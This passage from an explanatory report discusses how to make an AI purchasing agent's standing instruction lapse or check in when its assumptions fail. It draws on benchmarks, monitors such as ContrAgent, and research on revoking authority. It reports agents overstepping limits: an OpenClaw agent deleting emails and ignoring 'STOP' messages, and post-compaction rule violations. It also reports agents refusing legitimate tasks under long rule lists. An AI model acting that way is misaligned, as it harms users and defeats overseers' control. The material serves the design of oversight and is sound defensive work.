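| One signal | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% |
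| One signal with a higher threshold | 3.0 | 2.0 | 60% |
| Both of two independent signals | 4.1 | 0.4 | 91% |
| Both signals, when the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 4.1 | 10.0 | 29% |
| Either of two independent signals | 5.0 | 39.4 | 11% |

Requiring two signals to agree before the agent checks in gives the best results, but only if they go wrong for different reasons. A stock count and a usage report drawn from the same database will often be wrong together. Production plans and customer orders would make a better pair. Having the agent check in when either signal appears catches nearly every failure but doubles the number of false alarms.

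The manager can also have the agent check less often. A discontinued product normally stays discontinued, so the agent can leave the check until it is about to order. By then the chance that the assumption has failed is about 30%. If the signal still catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm 2% of the time when the assumption holds, about 95% of alarms are real. The advertising agent can't wait, because it spends $400 every day.

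Another remedy is to ignore a signal until it has lasted for some time. *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) describes drone software in which a rule can allow a speed reading above the limit if the speed soon drops again, because a single reading may be a sensor error. The software then takes longer to detect real failures. Designers also mark which conditions the software should monitor, since some failures are harmless and some facts take a lot of resources to observe.

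A trigger that waits for a signal to last can miss a fault that comes and goes. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, gives the example of a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. A rule that requires ten minutes of continuous failure would never trigger an alert.

Google recommends setting off an alarm only when a service's error rate is too high over both a long period and a short one, such as the last hour and the last five minutes. The long period shows that the problem is serious, and the short one shows that it is still happening. For a service that may fail 0.1% of requests in a month, an alarm based only on the last ten minutes could go off 144 times a day even though the service was meeting its target. Averaging over 36 hours prevents most of these alarms, but after a short total outage the alarm keeps sounding for a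 day and a half.

Alerts based on an error rate work for services with thousands of requests, but less well for quiet ones. If a service gets ten requests an hour, one failure is a 10% error rate and would raise the alarm immediately. A purchasing agent that places one order in ten weeks has even less data to average, so its triggers should mostly be single events that are significant on their own.

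### Three triggers for the purchasing agent

The agent already checks the production schedule and the design before every order. A trigger that watched the same records between orders would add little, for the same reason that Boutilier's early checks are often redundant. The manager should use triggers for what those checks can miss.

Suppose the decision of 10 May came out of a yearly product review. The manager could have written, "Before the first order after each product review, ask me whether we are keeping the product." The agent would have asked in June, even if the planners had not updated the schedule. Most of these questions will be false alarms, but there is only one a year for each product, and the answer covers all its parts. The trigger would miss a decision management made at any other time. It would also fail if the manager hadn't heard the outcome of the review and answered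 from memory.

The second trigger is for the stock count: "Ask me if the count changes by more than 50 units without a delivery or a production run to explain it." Fifty units is about a week's use, so small counting errors won't set it off. This trigger would have prevented the July order, when the warehouse scrapped 650 parts and set the count to zero. It would miss damp damage to parts on the shelf, which leaves the count unchanged. It would also miss a loss of ten units a week, unless the software added up unexplained changes since the last stocktake. Software should store the count from that stocktake because, as Maldaner and colleagues note, an agent can lose a count's starting point during a long task.

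The manager can base the check-in about suppliers on the rejected alternative: "Ask me if the other approved supplier can deliver within two weeks." That supplier charges $17 a unit instead of $18, so switching would save $500 an order, and the agent only has to look up the delivery time when it is about to buy. The trigger would miss a cheaper supplier that the company has not approved. It would also miss a decline in the current supplier's quality, which the workers who fit the parts would probably notice first.

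## Whether agents notice that a condition has failed

If the manager left all these checks to the language model, it would have to open the right record without being prompted, understand what the record means for the order, and still have the manager's conditions in its context months after 1 March. Researchers tested each of these abilities in 2026, and the models often failed.

### Remembering to look

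Prospective memory is remembering to do something at the right moment. Psychologists test it with Virtual Week, a board game in which players go through seven ordinary days and must carry out errands. *PM-Bench* adapts the game for AI agents.

The simulated week has 80 steps. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, chooses one of three ways to continue, and decides whether any of its other tasks is due. The week has 81 scored tasks, which appear in menus alongside decoys. Some tasks depend on the scene and others on the time. Fifteen depend on information the agent gets only by opening the right channel, such as its email, its bank balance or a waiting list. During the week, 11 updates cancel, change or reschedule tasks.

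The main score is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* counts tasks done when due, *FP* actions taken when they were not due, and *FN* due tasks left undone. An agent that does 60 of 80 due tasks and adds 20 wrong actions scores 75%.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Llama 3.3 70B, two Mistral models and three sizes of Qwen3, each in eight setups. According to the results tables, the eight models averaged 65.1% in the best setup. The abstract mistakenly reports that average as the best score, achieved by a GPT-5.4 agent. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% without any help.

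The table leaves out two setups that only recombine the helper agents' votes. The third column pools 15 tasks for each of eight models.

| Setup | Average F1 | Hidden-channel tasks caught, out of 120 | Actions taken when not due, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.0% | 4 | 199 |
| A running to-do list | 62.8% | 2 | 134 |
| Reminders that the model can switch on | 65.1% | 12 | 178 |
| Reminders every hour | 56.6% | 13 | 422 |
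| Reminders every half hour | 57.8% | 19 | 489 |
| Three helper agents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 6 | 273 |

The hidden-channel tasks most resemble the purchasing agent's conditions, which also depend on records the agent has to open. Half-hourly reminders produced the best result of any single-agent setup, but that was only 15.8%. They also raised wrong actions from about 25 to 61 per model per week. The reminders suggested channels to check without revealing what was in them, yet the models responded partly by doing more things that weren't due. The test's instructions may have encouraged this by allowing the agent to act when unsure.

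Another 24 tasks required the agent to check a clock. The models completed 46% of these on time without help and 60% with reminders every half hour. An expiry that only the model enforces also depends on the model checking the clock.

The manager's two conditions should be easier to remember, because the agent tests them before each order and the order acts as a cue. The agents in *PM-Bench* had no such cue for the hidden channels.

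### Keeping track of unfinished business

Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, ran the same simulated week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7. Average F1 was 47.9% without a memory system and 73.2% with theirs, PRO-MEMORY.

PRO-MEMORY stores each intention with its goal, any condition for acting on it, and the messages that support it. When something new happens, the model reviews each intention that might be affected and decides whether to act, look something up, wait, or drop it because it is complete or no longer wanted. In one example, the agent has to call an insurance desk at a set time, but a later message cancels the call. PRO-MEMORY deleted the intention, while a rival system that retrieves related notes kept it and later proposed the call again, which is much like the June order.

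Explicit tracking seems to help a lot, but PRO-MEMORY's particular design may not matter much. The best rival, in which a second agent watches the work and gives reminders, averaged 69.5%. For the two Claude models, PRO-MEMORY also learned from the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day, while its rivals received no such feedback. In repeated runs on three models without that feedback, it led the best rival by an average of only 1.9 points.

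### Facts that change without anyone saying so

An agent can also read the right message and miss its significance. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. Both remarks appear within conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

In half the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

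Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario. For the cyclist, one was whether the user still cycles to work. Another was a request for a maintenance plan for a bike the user rides every day, which assumes the old fact is still true. The last was a request for a commuting plan for the week, and a good answer has to account for the broken leg.

In each cell, the first figure is for changes to the same fact and the second is for knock-on effects. The last row shows results for CUPMEM, a prototype memory system that Chao and colleagues built.

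| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Request that depends on the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% / 25% | 1.5% / 1.5% | 42% / 23.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
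| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.3 70B and MiniMax M2.5 all scored below 15% overall.

The manager's instruction resembles the questions that assume the old fact, because it assumes the company will keep making the product. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but usually accepted it when the question assumed it. The manager could therefore have the agent answer a direct question before each order: "Do we still make this product, and has anything you have read suggested otherwise?" Chao and colleagues didn't test whether answering such a question first improves the next action, but it takes little effort to try.

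The main difficulty is often using the new information rather than retrieving it. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the first two kinds of question. Even when it had retrieved that remark, it failed 99% of the questions that assumed the old fact was still true.

CUPMEM reviews stored facts when new information arrives, before anyone asks about them. It looks for facts that the new information could affect, including in related areas. For example, if the user mentions moving house, it reviews stored facts about their commute. The model then keeps each fact, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or unresolved. Later answers can use only facts still marked as current.

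CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain on the first two kinds of question. On requests that depend on the new fact, which are closest to an agent's usual work, GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Marking a fact as outdated evidently doesn't ensure the model will act on the change.

### Recording what depends on what

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe software that also stores the links between facts. In their example, an agent has a note that a hotel has rooms available, a claim based on the note, and a decision based on the claim. When the hotel sells out, the software marks the note as superseded, then follows the links to mark the claim as needing verification and the decision as historical only. It keeps the original text of all three because someone may later ask what the agent knew at the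 time.

In a test of 300 questions across 100 cases, using DeepSeek V4 models, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best rival. The whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact. Most of that benefit came from a separate step that compares each question's premise with the facts marked as superseded. Without that step, errors on the 100 questions of this kind rose from 3 to 50. Following the links mattered less, since total errors rose only from 3 to 11 without it, and that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.057).

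The test was easy in some ways, because each case had only six earlier memories and the researchers supplied the links between them. In a company, somebody has to write those links down, and a manager who declares "this instruction assumes we still make the product" has written one. The declaration can be useful even if the purchasing agent can't check it, because any software that receives the May decision can search for instructions that depend on the product.

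The newest models in these tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026. Nobody appears to have published *PM-Bench* or *STALE* results for their successors. Those successors may well do better, as the newest models did with the false claims about records in Zhao and colleagues' study.

### Instructions lost in a summary

An agent can't follow a condition that is no longer in its context. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session nears that limit, the software usually has a model summarise the work so far, then replaces the full history with that summary. This is called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that information discarded this way no longer reaches the model later in the session. A condition from 1 March could disappear in April while the agent kept buying parts.

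Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported such a case in a post on 23 February 2026, which Simon Willison's weblog reproduces. Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." Yue wrote that this had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction.

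Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. Yue's explanation is that the agent lost an old instruction during compaction. That doesn't explain why, as screenshots show, the agent carried on after new messages that included "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW".

The general mechanism is well supported, however. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails without permission after compaction in 30 of them. This happened in 2 of the 25 sessions where the compaction summary kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) where it did not.

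Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One possible reason it did not fall to zero is that a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

Across a wider set of tests, the summarising methods kept an average of 17% of such instructions. They kept more when histories were shorter, about 90% in one set of 10,000-token sessions.

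*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern across seven models. The models never broke a rule before compaction but broke one 30% of the time afterwards. The rate was 38% when the compaction summary had dropped the rule and zero when the rule survived. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for firm safety norms. "Order only while the schedule has further runs" is the kind of local policy at risk.

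More capable models also lose rules during compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. In one task, the models had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

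Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its own files, but its rules may exist only in the conversation. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, earlier compaction barely affected task scores, so a manager who judges an agent by its finished work could easily miss that the agent had lost its rules.

The remedy is to keep conditions out of the text that gets summarised. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to copy the user's constraints into a list and attach it to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints, and the model complied in 93% to 96% of the follow-up tests. Chen reinserted the rule after each compaction, using about 47 tokens. This brought violations back to zero in the main test, but the method still failed in some other cases. OpenClaw loads its standing orders from a file at the start of each session, but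 the manager should make sure the conditions also return after each compaction.

### Soft and hard enforcement

Even a condition that is kept in every summary works only if the model obeys it. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) calls this soft enforcement: the software tells the agent its limits and how much it has used, and the agent is expected to stay within them. With hard enforcement, an external monitor tracks the agent's actions and stops it when it reaches a limit, whatever the model does. The paper describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents spent 11 days asking each other for clarification and ran up a bill of $47,000. Either kind of limit might have helped, but only a hard one would have worked if the agents had ignored it.

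An agent contract in this scheme has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and termination conditions. None is specifically for background assumptions, so "we still make this product" would have to be a termination condition. The monitor checks the time limit before each action, so the agent doesn't need to track when the contract expires.

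Ye and Tan tried the contracts in four experiments with Gemini 2.5 models. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 problems and another reviewed it. A contract allowing 50,000 tokens and three rounds cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The drop was not statistically significant but could still be real. The comparison exaggerates the effect of enforcement, because agents without a contract could take up to six rounds and agents with one saw their remaining budget. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of hard and soft enforcement.

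In another experiment, 50 teams of agents researched a topic each. The monitor stopped one runaway agent, but only after it had used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000. The number of tokens a model uses is known only when it finishes responding, so one long response can go well past the limit. (The two smaller experiments found that contracts reduced token use by 23% in crisis communication tasks, and that agents solved more logic puzzles when their contracts allowed more reasoning.)

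Going over a token budget once is usually tolerable, so a monitor can catch it afterward. But a purchasing agent's monitor has to check a $9,000 order before the agent sends it, because it's too late once the supplier has accepted.

### Checking each action in advance

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor that checks each action an agent proposes against a set of rules. If the action breaks a rule, ContrAgent blocks it and tells the agent why, for example that it must check the refund policy first.

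The rules are in temporal logic, which can express the order of events as well as what is true at one moment. A rule that forbids refunds before a policy check is

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

where U means "until" and G means "always". Either no refund happens until a check does, or no refund ever happens. The software tracks each rule with a small state machine that it updates after every action, so it doesn't need a language model to enforce the rules.

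Temporal logic can also make an instruction lapse for good. Let "failed" mean that the production schedule no longer meets the manager's condition, and "renewed" that the manager has confirmed the instruction again:

G(failed → ((¬order U renewed) ∨ G ¬order))

After a failure, the monitor blocks every order until the manager renews the instruction, even if the schedule fills up in the meantime.

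Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with other methods on customer service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The rules permitted some of the tasks and forbade others. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each action | 24% | 98% |
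| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the rules in the instructions prevented most violations, but it also made the agent refuse a lot of legitimate work. Such refusals increased with the number of rules, and the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks that had ten or more. A manager who gives a purchasing agent a long list of conditions could find that it refuses legitimate purchases in the same way.

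On the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rules in the instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Newer models would probably follow written rules better than either of these models. A monitor's advantage is that its verdicts don't depend on which model the company uses.

However, a monitor enforces only the rules it has. Xiao and colleagues also replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken procedures. ContrAgent caught about 75% of them, and almost all the ones it missed were cases its rules didn't cover.

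### What software can check

Ordinary software can enforce a condition that reduces to a comparison, a count or an order of events. The table sorts some of the purchasing agent's possible conditions.

| Condition | Can ordinary software check it? |
|---|---|
| The instruction ends on 31 May | Yes, against its own clock |
| Orders total no more than $10,000 a week | Yes, by adding the proposed order to those already placed |
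| The manager has approved the first order since the product review | Yes, from the order of events |
| Planned runs need at least 400 units | Yes, if it can read the production schedule |
| The supplier is still a sensible choice | Only in part, for example by counting rejected deliveries |
| No email suggests that the company may drop the product | No, someone or something has to interpret the emails |
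| Nothing else important has changed | No |

A monitor can't check the fourth condition from a record of the agent's actions alone, because checking it also requires the schedule. Xiao and colleagues limited one of their tests to 37 rules that their software could check from the names, contents and order of the agent's actions, and left out rules that needed facts from the company's database. For the fourth condition, the manager would have to connect the monitor to the schedule. If the monitor relied on the agent to report that the schedule was full, checking the condition would again depend on the model.

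Conditions that depend on meaning still need a person or a model to check them. In another test, ContrAgent identified 87% of unsafe records, and most of those it missed were unsafe because of what the text meant. Xiao and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate check of the content.

The manager can combine the two approaches by having a model read the emails and raise a flag if one suggests that the company may drop the product. Ordinary software then blocks all orders until the manager clears the flag. The model can stop a purchase but can't authorise one that the other conditions forbid. A false alarm therefore leads to a question, and the schedule check still applies if the model misses an email. The models in *STALE* would often miss such emails. Even when asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to recognise 31% of the knock-on changes.

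## What happens when the agent pauses or its authority lapses

A lapse in authority or a check-in trigger can interrupt an agent partway through a task. Suppose the schedule check works, and on 3 June ordinary software blocks the order for 500 units. The agent may still have a price quote that expires on Friday, or may have asked another agent to book the delivery.

### Four ways to respond

The agent can stop at once, finish the step it is on, move to a safe holding state, or continue with reduced powers. The best choice depends on how much harm or delay each would cause before somebody answers.

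Stopping at once suits the June order. The supplier has received nothing, and the factory can manage without the parts for now.

If an agent must pause or its authority lapses while it is moving 200 units from one warehouse to another in the company's records, it should finish that step. If it stops after deducting the units from the first warehouse but before adding them to the second, the records will be 200 units short. The manager should define in advance what counts as a step, or the agent may treat the whole job as one.

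An AI agent booking a trip should move to a holding state if it learns that the meeting the trip is for is in doubt. It can keep a refundable hotel reservation, since the room might be gone if it cancels and tries to rebook, and put off buying the flight, since that would commit the money.

If an agent runs the refrigeration in a vaccine store, stopping it does more harm than letting it continue. If its authority expires on a Saturday night, it should keep the vaccines between 2°C and 8°C but no longer be allowed to change that range or switch off units to save electricity.

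*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes choosing the response mainly by whether the task is reversible. If a reversible task fails, the system can automatically hand it to another agent, but a failure in an irreversible and critical task calls for immediate termination or a human decision. This works for a payment, but in the vaccine store the termination itself is irreversible. The principal should therefore ask how easily they could undo a stop as well as the action.

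Preparation makes any of the four safer. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wants a model to plan for an abrupt shutdown before it does anything irreversible. The model can back up data, try a dry run, and record what it has done and how to reverse it, so that whoever takes over knows where it stopped.

An agent also may not stop when its software reports that it has. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks for building agents, and in all of them some actions still took effect after a cancellation. Five of the six could pause for approval before an action, but the pause held back only the branch of work awaiting approval. Another action launched at the same moment went ahead, so a manager who clicked "reject" would have been too late to stop it. This gap may rarely matter in everyday use, because models doing ordinary customer service tasks made their changes one at a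 time. Khan closed the gap with a separate program that must allow each action before it takes effect, which works only if no action can bypass it.

### When nobody answers

The Amazon Web Services guide *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns against approval steps with no time limit or fallback, because the agent stalls indefinitely if the reviewer is away. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default.

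The principal has to choose that default when writing the instruction. Once the manager is unreachable, only the agent can decide, and it has the least information about the company's plans. It would have to guess whether silence means approval. The silence may even have the same cause as the failed assumption, for instance if the company moved the manager to another job when it dropped the product.

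With three weeks of stock and a one-week delivery time, the purchasing agent needs an answer within two weeks. It could ask the manager first, a deputy after two working days, and the head of production planning after five, and order nothing if none of them replies. The head of production planning is probably the best backup, because a deputy who never heard about the May decision might approve the order just to avoid a delay.

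Some products already have a fallback for when the user can't be reached. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions and can block them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and if there is no user to ask, the software ends the process. Ending the process is usually fine for programming, because the files stay where they are, but the vaccine store would need a different rule.

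### Work already under way

Suppose the purchasing agent had passed its order to a logistics agent, which queued it for the supplier just before the instruction lapsed. Stopping the purchasing agent wouldn't remove the order from the queue.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) calls the state the manager wants "root-scoped authorization quiescence". The root is the original grant of authority, here the manager's instruction. The root is quiescent when it can no longer lead to any new protected action, such as an accepted order, and there is a record of every such action that was still open or got through while the shutdown was spreading. Other work can continue. Even together, a confirmed cancellation, a closed program and a revoked password don't establish quiescence, because the order may already be in somebody else's queue.

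Their method has three parts. The first is a cut, in which a central ledger retires the instruction so that nobody can issue or widen permissions under it. The second is a fence at each system that can carry out a protected action, such as the gateway that sends orders to the supplier. Once its fence is in place, the system refuses any request that relies on the retired instruction. The third is a receipt. The systems can't all install their fences at the moment of the cut, so an order may get through in between, and the system that lets it through must issue a receipt for it.

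The third part accounts for tasks in transit. Each task that passes between systems has a unique number. Let *T* be the set of tasks that systems had sent under the old instruction when the cut came, *S* the tasks for which the systems now produce sending records, and *R* the tasks with a final receipt showing that a system accepted them, refused them or let them expire. The accounts balance only if

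*S* = *T* = *R*

The check compares individual tasks because totals could match by accident, for instance if one order got lost and another arrived twice.

The result is "not quiescent" if some work is known to be live, "indeterminate" if evidence is missing, and "quiescent" otherwise. Waiting longer never changes "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent". Zhu and Wang also prove that if a system can neither list its pending work nor block it, no outside observer can reliably tell whether the old authority is still active. The manager should therefore find out in March whether the company can recall a queued order.

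The logistics agent may also work for a second manager. It can continue a shared task if that manager's permission is sufficient by itself, but the system must explicitly switch the task to that permission. Otherwise, the agent could keep using the first manager's expired authority under the second manager's name.

Zhu and Wang tested the method in 17 simulated cases, all of which turned out as they had specified. In two, the worker program confirmed a cancellation and then submitted an action it had already scheduled, and the receiving system accepted it. The same happened in a case with a cut but no fence. With a cut and a fence, the system refused the action in both cases. It also refused after a restart and when a program was working from outdated records. The tests used only local software, with no real suppliers or online services, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how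 many suppliers could support it.

Quiescence also doesn't undo actions already taken. If the supplier accepted the order before the fence was in place, the parts will arrive unless somebody cancels the order, so the instruction needs a separate rule for accepted orders.

### Passing on less authority

When an agent's authority lapses, the lapse is easier to enforce if its sub-agents never had much authority. OpenAI's Model Spec requires sub-agents to work under the same scope as the agent that delegated to them and to obey requests to stop. Tomašev and colleagues go further and say that an agent should pass on only a strict subset of its permissions, limited to what the smaller task needs. A sub-agent that compares delivery times for the purchasing agent needs permission to read the suppliers' websites but not to place orders.

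If a purchasing agent with a $10,000 weekly spending cap gives each of two helpers the same cap, they could spend $20,000 between them without either going over. The agent should divide its cap between them instead, and no helper's permission should last longer than the agent's own.

The sub-agent also needs to know the conditions. Anthropic points out that, to a sub-agent, an instruction from the main agent looks like a user's request, so the task appears fully authorised. A sub-agent told only to "order 500 units" has no reason to check the production schedule. Claude Code's auto mode therefore reviews a task when the main agent hands it over, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user asked for, and again when the sub-agent returns its results.

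Tomašev and colleagues propose cancelling permissions along the whole chain at once if something looks suspicious. They also suggest points in long chains where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or halt and ask the human for fresh authority. They report no experiments with either proposal.

### What to put in a check-in message

AWS recommends that an approval request include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history so far. For a standing instruction, the request should open with the assumption that failed. "Approve order for 500 units?" would be a poor message because the part, supplier and price look the same as always.

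Suppose the manager renewed the purchasing instruction at the end of May without having heard about the product. On 3 June the agent could write:

> The instruction to order 500 units whenever stock falls below 200 lapsed today because we may no longer make the product. The instruction requires production runs that need at least 400 units, but the schedule, which planners last confirmed on 1 June, shows no runs in the next ten weeks. There was a product review on 10 May, but I can't find its outcome. I have paused one order for 500 units, worth $9,000. The supplier has not received it, and no other agent is working on it. You have three options. First, you could let the instruction end. This costs nothing if the product is gone, but if the schedule is wrong, the factory runs out of parts around 24 June. Second, you could buy 100 units for $1,800, enough for two more weeks, while you find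 out. Third, you could renew the instruction and buy all 500 units, but most of the $9,000 is wasted if the product is gone. Delivery takes a week, so I need your answer by 17 June.

The evidence lets the manager recognise a false alarm, such as a schedule that planners cleared for a holiday. The first option includes the cost of doing nothing because a cautious manager might otherwise always choose it. The statement about what has been paused should come from the order system's records, since an agent may report that it has stopped an order that is still in a queue.

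### Approval by habit

A good message doesn't help if the manager has stopped reading the agent's messages. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, most of which are to run a command or change a file. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%.

Most of these commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Researchers replaced one request in each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

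The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the drop during a session is what you would expect if people approve by habit. Auto mode might not help with the June order, because it checks for destructive or unauthorised actions, and a routine purchase from the usual supplier is neither.

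Many people even turn permission requests off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more autonomy.

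Developers also have reasons to keep questions rare. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the things that make the model annoying and less useful. Managers will probably read every question if they get only a few a month. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting low-risk work through without interruption and requiring more of the reviewer, such as a written justification, when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

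### One click or one assumption at a time

Renewal can become a habit as well, especially if it takes only a click on a "Renew" button.

The alternative is to ask about each assumption separately: are we keeping the product, does the design still use this part, and is this supplier still the right one? The same Claude Code users who approve 97% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This suggests that people push back when they have something specific to judge, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the form of the question matters. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of renewal directly.

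The longer form is worth using even if its separate questions catch only one more failure in ten than a single click. Given the 30% chance that something changes between orders, and with no other checks, that would save an average of 0.3 × 0.1 × $9,000 = $270 an order, for a few minutes' work.

They can still fail if the form has "yes" already ticked, or if the manager has to answer the same three questions for 300 parts. The form should ask about each product once and leave out anything that software has just checked. It should ask for facts where it can, because "When is the next production run?" is harder to answer by reflex than "Is the product still in production?" The manager needs a way to answer "I don't know", which should send the question to production planning.

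### The purchasing instruction in full

The instruction below illustrates what the manager could have written on 1 March; its wording is untested. It is much longer than the original, but most of the text would be the same for all 300 parts, so the company would write that text only once. The order system should enforce the spending limits, the two conditions and the end date. The instruction runs for three months because renewing it after every order, though sensible for one part, would take too long for 300. The last check-in trigger is a catch-all.

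> **Task.** When stock of this part falls below 200, order 500 units from our current supplier. Spend at most $10,000 a week, and at most $20,000 in total before I renew this instruction.
>
> **Assumptions.** We still make the product. Its design still uses this part. The stock count matches what is on the shelf. The supplier is still a sensible choice. You can check the first two, but only partly check the others.
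>
> **Conditions.** Before each order, check that:
>
> - planners have confirmed the production schedule in the past eight days, and runs in the next ten weeks need at least 400 units
> - your copy of the bill of materials has matched engineering's database in the past 24 hours, it lists this part, and no approved change removes the part in the next ten weeks
>
> If either condition is false, this instruction lapses. Otherwise, if you can't confirm both, order nothing and ask me.
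>
> **Expiry.** This instruction ends at 18:00 factory time on 31 May, by the order system's clock. Ask me to renew it a week earlier, with a separate question for each assumption you can't fully check. You may not renew it yourself.
>
> **Check-in triggers.** Order nothing and ask me:
>
> - before the first order after each product review
> - if the stock count changes by more than 50 units without a delivery or production run to explain it
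> - if the other approved supplier can deliver within two weeks
> - if anything else you read suggests that these orders no longer make sense
>
> **Other agents.** You may ask another agent to look up prices and delivery times, but not to place orders. Pass on these conditions with the task. Its access ends when yours does.
>
> **If you pause or this instruction lapses.** Send no new orders, and withdraw any that the supplier has not accepted. If the supplier has accepted an order but not shipped it, ask for a free hold and let me decide whether to cancel. Stop any tasks you gave to other agents, and report each one as finished, stopped or unknown. You may keep reading the stock count and the schedule.
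>
> **Who to ask.** Tell me which assumption is in doubt, your evidence, what you have paused, and what each option would cost. If I haven't answered after two working days, ask my deputy. After five, ask the head of production planning. If nobody answers, don't treat that as approval, and order nothing.

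## How much of the problem declarations can remove

The manager's full instruction declares four assumptions, but the orders depend on many more. A sceptic could say that declaring assumptions is therefore nearly pointless. Nobody can list every precondition of an action, as McCarthy's rowboat example showed, and the most dangerous assumptions are the ones nobody thinks of. On this view, declarations miss the worst cases and mainly protect the manager against mistakes that somebody would have caught anyway.

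### The argument from incompleteness

Economists accept that nobody can list every contingency in a contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals people give AI systems with contracts, which almost always leave something out. Even a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

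Contracts have gaps because people can't imagine every circumstance, thinking and drafting take effort, and some facts are impossible to observe or to prove to a court. All three reasons apply to the manager, who didn't think of the product's future, wouldn't spend an afternoon on one part, and can't define "a sensible supplier" in a way that software could check. Professional drafters leave gaps too. *Termination of Agencies*, a Canadian law reform report, criticizes a statute on powers of attorney that lists death, disability, bankruptcy and revocation as events that end an agent's authority but leaves out several others, including the passing of time.

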